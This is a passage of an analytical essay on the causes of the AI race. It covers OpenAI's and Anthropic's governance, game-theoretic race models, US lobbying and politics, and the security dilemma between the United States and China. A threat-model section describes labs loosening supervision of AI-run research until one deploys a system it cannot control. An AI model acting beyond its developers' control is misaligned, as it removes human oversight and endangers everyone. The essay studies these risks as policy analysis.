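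If money drives the race, the race should also slow when money gets scarce. OpenAI may provide a test, since it filed confidentially for a share offering in May 2026 and then postponed it to 2027. The reports agree on the delay but not on the reason. In June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that attributed the delay to unsettled markets, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. According to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Altman denied in September that markets were the reason but called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, discussed the delay alongside growing worries about safety.

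Later events favour the financial explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was seeking at most $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. If OpenAI buys fewer chips as a result, investors will have slowed the lab after its leader's warnings failed to do so.

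### What the safeguards have blocked

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw pressure from investors and designed their companies to resist it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled and that capped investors' returns. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 failed because nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

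In the restructuring that followed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. State officials had helped to preserve the nonprofit's formal control, but the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, the rule that would have cost investors the most money.

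Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) states that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and calls the duty more significant than OpenAI's foundation. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a board for neglecting such a duty. The status therefore does little to make reluctant directors give up profit for safety, although it protects those who choose to.

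Anthropic's other safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the trust worked shortly before the listing. It could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the trust could have lost a dispute with management even though it had the right to elect a majority of the board.

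The listing changed the balance of control again. Anthropic (2026) offered the public only its Class A shares, one of five share classes in the filing according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which seems to him to serve good governance rather than AI safety. There is no well-known case of the trust stopping a model or a funding round.

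These arrangements keep outside shareholders from taking control, which weakens the case for blaming investors alone. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot vote its founders out. Investors can refuse to buy the next issue of shares, and employees who own shares have their own reasons to want growth, but neither group can replace the chief executive with someone who would move faster. The founders are now fairly safe from dismissal, yet they still say they will not slow down alone. Competition between labs is therefore a better explanation than shareholder control.

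### *Racing to the Precipice*

Theorists described this competitive pressure before OpenAI existed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

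Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

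*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and the more rivals it has, the less often that happens.

The result changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, which would give it an expected value of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can therefore afford to be only as safe as

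*s* = Δ / *e*

before the second team finds it worthwhile to gamble. With *e* equal to 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 0.1 allows 10%. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all. In the example with two teams, public knowledge raises the average risk from 50% to about 67%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues warned that better information about rivals can be dangerous.

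Extra teams sometimes reduce the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

When luck affects who wins, evenly matched labs also gain the most from speeding up. Economists often use an S-shaped curve, the logit, to turn a lead into a probability *p* of winning. With two labs, the benefit of speeding up slightly is then proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for labs with equal chances and 0.09 for a lab with a 90% or a 10% chance, so evenly matched labs gain nearly three times as much from the same small step. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the second team has no reason to gamble once the leader has chosen its safety level. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*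 (2026), which tested human players, identifies being behind as a cause of unsafe choices. Players often chose the unsafe option, even when their own risk could reach 90%. A large lead may therefore make the leader more cautious without doing the same for the lab behind it.

### The University of Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add budgets, which the 2013 model lacks. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

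If more firms share the same total industry resources, each devotes a larger part of its budget to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The number of firms alone is therefore enough to change how much they spend on safety, even if nobody's character changes.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to lose on average from the arrival of AGI. Below that size, they can expect to benefit. An example with invented figures shows why firms would race at an expected loss. The prize is worth 100 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 500. If a firm stays out and its rivals run a 30% risk of doom, it expects to lose 150. If it joins them as one of five equal competitors, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 70% chance that the winner's AGI goes well, which together are worth 14, so its expected loss falls to 136. The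 firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but while others are building it, joining is better than staying out unless its entry raises the risk of doom by more than about 2.7 percentage points.

This fits the behaviour of lab leaders who call the technology dangerous while spending billions on it. In a summary of the research from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where he is dean, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want regulation for selfish reasons, because under common limits none of them would have to sacrifice safety to keep up. The model explains the leaders' public warnings without treating them as either noble or dishonest, and it implies that a warning is weak evidence of how a leader would act alone.

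Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare four kinds of policy:

- **Consolidation** reduces the number of competitors, so each firm spends a larger share on safety. Antitrust law may stand in the way, and a merged company would hold more power.
- **Limits on resources**, such as computing power, always delay AGI. Their effect on the risk of doom depends on the size of the market. When there are few firms, extra resources can make each one safer, because it can afford both safety and speed, so a limit may backfire. Above the critical size the effect reverses.
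- **Commitment devices** let a firm promise credibly to go slower and spend more on safety. Its rivals should respond by slowing down too.
- **A public project** that puts safety ahead of speed offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more cautious.

Dziuda suggests combining the first two by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order matters because supporting a crowded industry would mostly speed up development.

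Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem and separates two reasons why labs go too fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and each of three labs bears only a third of the danger its haste adds. In his main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If the prize stopped depending on speed, more than nine tenths of that difference would disappear, even if each lab still ignored the danger to the others. The share attributed to the prize depends on which problem is removed first, and averages 65% over both orders.

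Gan assumes that labs race, so his calculation cannot show that they do. He took the 75% from an example by AI Futures Project, and set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The calculation is useful for showing how strong that pull has to be. Without it, a lab would accept another month's delay to reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.75%. At the assumed pace, a month's delay reduces it by 8.3%, so something powerful must be stopping the labs from delaying.

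Market competition need not cause a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome within the class of strategies the paper mainly studies. If the danger is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the same two firms with the same profits might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In that middle range, market structure alone does not determine the outcome, and leaders and their beliefs can affect it.

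Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide a new AI model for a while before release, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, and knowing that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut corners. Real labs choose repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide, at least where rivals can respond to what they learn.

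### The race to the bottom as a threat model

Of the possible catastrophes, this explanation best predicts a loss of control that nobody wanted and some people saw coming. In this scenario, several labs are nearly level, and one shortens its tests to release a model first. The others follow to keep their customers. Each then lets AI do more of its research with less supervision, because careful checking would put it behind its rivals. Eventually one lab deploys a system it cannot control. Unlike the overconfident builders in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, every builder here may estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead.

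Ordinary law deters such behaviour by making companies pay for the damage they cause. The International AI Safety Report describes a market failure in which the cost of developing a product does not reflect its full cost to society. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the race will stop only if companies bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But no company can pay for the worst cases. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, and its shareholders can lose roughly no more than its market value of about $1.2 trillion. Liability may discourage moderate accidents, but it works poorly against the disasters critics fear most unless companies have to pay for risks before anything goes wrong.

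Competition can also lead companies to delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, especially when the companies' technologies are similar. But some firms may wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. This reason to wait probably applies more to a business adding AI to an existing product than to frontier labs, whose investors have already paid for the chance to be first.

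The corporate explanation explains less about great-power war, and the remedies it suggests can make it easier to seize power, as merging the labs did in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### Would states without shareholders race too?

The Soviet Union built a huge nuclear arsenal without a stock market, so capitalism cannot be the cause of technological races in general. Rivalry between states can be enough. This suggests that the causes in the earlier formula may be joined by "or", so removing the profit motive would not guarantee an end to the race.

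Profit may still be an important cause of the AI race, even though the Soviet Union pursued an arms race without it. The Soviet government developed weapons after its rival had shown that they worked. Private companies built today's AI industry before any government had a comparable project, with investors willing to spend sums that few legislatures would have approved for an unproven technology. Without these companies and investors, the race would probably have cost less and begun later, and the delay would matter if safety research needs time. China is not a clear example of a race without the profit motive, because Alibaba and Moonshot are companies with customers and investors. A government that took over the labs would remove shareholders from the decision, but it would still have to decide how to respond to foreign rivals.

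### The race to the top

Amodei answers the charge that AI companies are in a race to the bottom with his idea of a Race to the Top, and companies do copy one another's good practices to some extent. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the International AI Safety Report, though evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited.

A practice spreads most easily when it helps a company recruit or sell and takes little time. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it wants limits on speed to bind the whole industry. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which rivals respond only partially when one lab slows down alone. In the University of Chicago model, a single firm's promise is more effective, provided that its rivals believe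 it. Anthropic's plan suggests that it does not expect its rivals to slow down just because it does.

Copying safety practices may also achieve too little, even if every company takes part. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. In his model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the share the model assumes, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Lowering it further, to 4.1%, depends on slowing down, the practice a company competing for customers has least reason to copy.

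## The case for blaming domestic politics and forms of government

The US government could make all the leading American AI labs slow down together, but it hardly uses that power. Officials usually cite competition with China as the reason. The case for blaming domestic politics is that Americans who stood to gain contracts, lighter regulation or votes worked for years to make that reason persuasive. If so, the race between the two countries originates in American politics, and a different balance of interests in Washington could slow it even if China's policies stayed the same.

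### How a foreign threat becomes useful at home

The political scientist Jack Snyder set out the general argument in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He asked why great powers such as Germany and Japan kept expanding after their expansion had begun to unite other countries against them. His answer starts with an imbalance in which a few people gain a lot from an aggressive policy, while the many who pay for it each pay only a little. The same imbalance affects safety rules. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and be worth $20 to each of 300 million citizens. Its total benefits would be six times its costs, but each company would have a reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon defending it for the sake of $20.

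Usually no single group is strong enough to get its way, so groups trade support. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs on grain and industrialists wanted a navy. Each backed the other's demand, so Germany antagonised both Russia, which exported grain, and Britain, which feared the navy. Nobody had chosen that result as a strategy. These coalitions justify themselves with what Snyder calls myths, such as the belief that a country can be secure only by expanding. Coalition leaders who repeat these myths for long enough may come to believe them.

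Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, describes how the persuasion works. As Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody presents it as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures and the audience accepts the claim. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. A senator who would ask what an ordinary subsidy costs may not ask when the subject is national survival. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how writers justify the comparison with the Soviet–American rivalry and the many ways to challenge it.

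### Who promoted the race narrative

The race narrative is the public claim that the United States and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one of them will win. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces its spread, and Liu drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears of losing date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

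In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used competition with China as an argument against regulation. He warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

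Defence contractors wanted military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Scale AI won a $249 million contract, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in his essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

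Other promoters of the race had less to gain financially. Several officials who designed the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips, had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to this circle and its belief that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Open Philanthropy had links to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but fear explains these officials' conduct better than profit does. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Liu's article is more credible on this point because it criticised the newsletter's own funder.

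Interests seem to have shaped what people inferred from the race narrative. The race was a reason to deny China advanced chips under President Biden, but became a reason to sell them under President Trump. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the administration planned to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal partly to technology companies that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the export controls.

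US chip policy reversed after a new coalition came to power in Washington, although the rival was the same. This suggests that domestic interests decide how the United States competes. The evidence is imperfect because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also gave officials a reason to doubt the controls. Both presidents wanted to win, so the reversal doesn't suggest that changing the coalition would end the race.

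Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that American actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The record of speeches and contracts supports "promoted" better than "constructed", since China's State Council did announce its goal for 2030. The record also shows who gained from a policy more clearly than it shows that the narrative caused the policy. Showing causation would require evidence of decisions that officials would have made differently without the narrative.

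### Four fights over regulation

In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents told Californians, on a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he objected because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The campaign may have influenced him, but his explanation did not rely on China.

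At the federal level, the China argument became official policy. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that his AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation. OpenAI's submission to the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. By then, much of the industry's influence did not depend on lobbying, because Trump had appointed people from the industry. Sacks was an investor in AI companies, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

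The industry did less well in Congress. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. According to NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Washington, members of both parties twice blocked attempts to limit state AI laws that year. In December Trump issued an executive order on overriding state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes that order as a forerunner of his later one on frontier models.

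That later order is the best-documented case. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release, and officials spent weeks drafting a response. Under their draft, developers could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the draft. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

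Sacks, who had left his post in March, had called Trump that morning. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly called him too. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters, "we're leading China", and said he did not want to get in the way of that. An unnamed source told journalists that he simply "hates regulation".

In the study of war, a factor that stays constant cannot by itself explain a change, and the same rule applies here. Neither China's position nor Trump's dislike of regulation changed between Wednesday, when the White House sent out the invitations, and Thursday, when it cancelled the signing. The phone calls were new, so they explain the cancellation better, although they would have achieved little with a president who did not already share the callers' assumptions.

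Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still provides for voluntary access, but for up to 30 days instead of 90, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only one other notable difference. The callers had therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and shortened an optional test, though not to the 14 days that some in the industry had wanted. Their China argument was enough to stop the ceremony, but it was weak for this order. Even the original 90 days would have been only a third of the nine-month lag that one estimate gave for Chinese models, and developers could have kept working on their next model in the meantime.

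Companies also helped write later policy. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who said Zuckerberg thought of the White House accord of September 2026 during a state dinner for China's President Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it himself, though Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing event without signing. A separate draft order would have created a self-regulatory body for frontier labs, but work on it stopped, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

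### What the super PACs bought

A super PAC is an American campaign group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest one in AI, Leading the Future, is funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described it in August as a $140 million network. Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, quotes Leading the Future as promising to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

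AI investors followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and soon got a major bill it wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) says the investors want a Congress that favours lighter regulation. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, paid for messages intended to raise fears about China. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retells that story from Wired with evident satisfaction. People's Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, so it benefits from presenting American fears of China as the product of paid campaigns.

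Industry money also went to groups that favour safety rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws, ran for Congress in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that these groups, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who said he would not take his cues from either side.

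Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 won their primaries, according to a count on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. This record is less impressive than it looks, because a group that wants grateful legislators can support people who were going to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI groups changed tactics when voters of both parties turned against them. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis. In November most of the Republicans they had supported lost, and so did their biggest general election bet, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

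These results fit Snyder's mechanism quite well. Concentrated interests have the greatest advantage when most people pay no attention, as with the wording of an executive order. Once voters care about an issue, their spending can work against them. Bores thought the money spent against him had drawn attention to AI.

### What happened to a lab that sought limits

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted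 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about speed. It does show what a lab may risk by putting conditions on its work for the government. Other companies can see that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's refusal as a danger to the country, which is a very direct form of securitization. But the damage to Anthropic was limited, since its record share offering went ahead two months after it lost in the appeals court.

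The government has also slowed AI down when officials wanted to. According to Kahn, the White House cited national security when it stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely, though tests had found that model almost as capable. Presenting AI as a threat to survival can therefore justify slowing its development as well as racing ahead. In both disputes, the administration wanted to decide who could use powerful AI, and it resisted limits that a company or fixed rules would have imposed.

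### Does the form of government matter?

China's Communist Party can stop a company almost overnight. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and submit many of them to a security assessment. No Chinese company could fund candidates who would repeal such rules, or sue the government with much hope of winning.

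The party uses these powers mainly to protect political order. Guo and Zhang mapped which words occur together in official documents on AI from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is most closely associated with "stability". In the American texts, "safety" is closest to "robustness" and "reliability". The terms at the centre of Chinese enforcement concern generated content and its labelling. Word associations do not show what regulators do, but these are consistent with the 2023 rules, which exclude systems that companies do not offer to the public. A lab could therefore train a dangerously capable model for its own research without being subject to those rules.

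In China, pressure to build also comes from local governments. Provincial and city officials have long earned promotion by delivering growth, so when Beijing names a favoured industry, many of them subsidise it at once. This happened with solar panels and electric cars, and both industries ended up with far too many factories. Xi complained about the habit in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The officials' competition for promotion resembles the competition for profit among American companies.

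Industrial policy influences the direction of AI development as well as its scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers emphasize different goals from American labs partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of the constraints they face. Some of those constraints come from Washington. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American chip controls raised the cost of Chinese AI while companies adapted with models that need less computing power. Beijing's industrial plans still fund the companies that could build superintelligence, even if the plans don't aim at it.

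Power is divided in the United States, so almost any change is easy to block. This division protected state safety laws from Congress, and the courts gave Anthropic at least one victory. But it also makes even popular new federal rules hard to pass. Kahn cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. A system with many vetoes favours speed by default, because the industry keeps accelerating when the law doesn't change.

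Elections can correct this, but slowly. Americans do not vote for Congress again until November 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Elections also give politicians a reason to warn about falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the opposition leader in the Senate, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough. He made the comparison even though his party had no stake in Trump's deregulation.

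Snyder thought that democracies and collective dictatorships restrain themselves better than governments divided among a few powerful interest groups, and that a single dictator might or might not show restraint. Neither China nor the United States fits neatly into one of these types. China has moved from collective leadership towards rule by one man, while a few companies have unusual access to an elected American president. China could probably slow AI development faster if Xi decided to. The American system gives outsiders more ways to demand a slowdown and to keep it in place after the leader changes. So far neither government has used its powers to limit how capable its own companies' models become.

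### Deregulation and entrenched autocracy

One threat is that governments deregulate AI under the pretext of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the race. One government drops safeguards because of its rival, and the rival does the same. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation to spread first, followed by the ability to make biological weapons and finally uncontrollable AGI. This resembles the race to the bottom among companies, except that governments have the authority to stop it and choose not to.

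The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and the advantage gained outweighs the added danger. Abiri disputes all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so moving faster gives only a brief lead. This argument fails if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then become permanent. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help an industry, as environmental standards helped makers of electric cars. That argument is weaker for frontier labs, since a carmaker has years to adapt to a standard, while a lab may lose customers within weeks.

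The other threat model is an autocracy that AI makes permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. AI could help a government find organisers before a protest began. Unlike a lab head who seized power, such a government already has a police force and a legal system, so it needs AI only to replace the people who might refuse its orders. China is the usual example because of its existing surveillance, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an elected government may also want to keep the option of mass surveillance.

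The remedies for these two dangers conflict. People who mainly fear a permanent Chinese autocracy will want the United States to win and may accept fewer rules to achieve that, an attitude that people who mainly fear deregulation will see as the problem.

### A convenient story can still be true

The race narrative can be true even if Scale AI or OpenAI gained from it, just as the opposite view can be true even though it serves the Chinese Communist Party's interests. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that advanced AI will reshape weapons and medicine, and that the competition will also shape the technology's ethical character. Anthropic makes a similar case about the balance of power, and it has supported both export controls and safety rules, so the narrative is not merely an excuse for deregulation.

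The narrative combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that Chinese companies are close behind, which the test scores largely support. The second is that China's government is trying to win a race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies this and argues, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. The third is that safety rules would give China the lead. The lobbyists rely most on this claim, but it does not follow from the other two. A dangerous rival is also a reason to protect models from theft and to find their flaws before the rival does, and the order that Sacks helped to delay would have done some of this.

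A false narrative about a race may also become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China could feel forced to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Liu reports that when the AI Action Plan appeared in 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Hawks in each country can weaken moderates in the other in this way. Once both governments had responded, each would have a real rival, and defeating the lobbyists who started the race would no longer be enough to end it.

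## The case for blaming the international system

The case for blaming the international system is that the United States and China would probably race even if the lobbyists in Washington gave up and cautious people who would rather nobody built superintelligence took power in both countries. Each government would still be afraid to hold back alone, because it would see the other's data centres growing without knowing how they will be used, and it could not ask a court to make the other stop.

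This argument rests on the security dilemma and the commitment problem, which political scientists developed while studying armies and nuclear weapons. It does not require anyone to be greedy or reckless.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. A group that fears attack builds up its power to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants protection, so they arm too, and the group ends up with more to fear than before, even if nobody wants conquest.

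In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why even contented states suffer from this. Cooperation benefits everyone if others cooperate too, but it "may bring disaster if they do not", and no authority can make them cooperate. In an example he took from Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all keep their places, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one himself.

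Jervis also explained why the security dilemma is worse at some times than at others. It is mild when defence is easier than attack, because a state that can protect itself cheaply need not respond to every weapon its neighbour buys. It is also mild when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. For example, a state that builds fortresses does little to alarm its neighbours, because fortresses cannot be used to invade them.

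Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model such as Anthropic's Mythos can find flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them, or in another country's software so that spies can exploit them. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which purpose it serves. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who fear that it will, for example by helping states or terrorists invent new biological weapons, but also says researchers do not yet know whether they could shift the balance towards defenders.

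### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave later.

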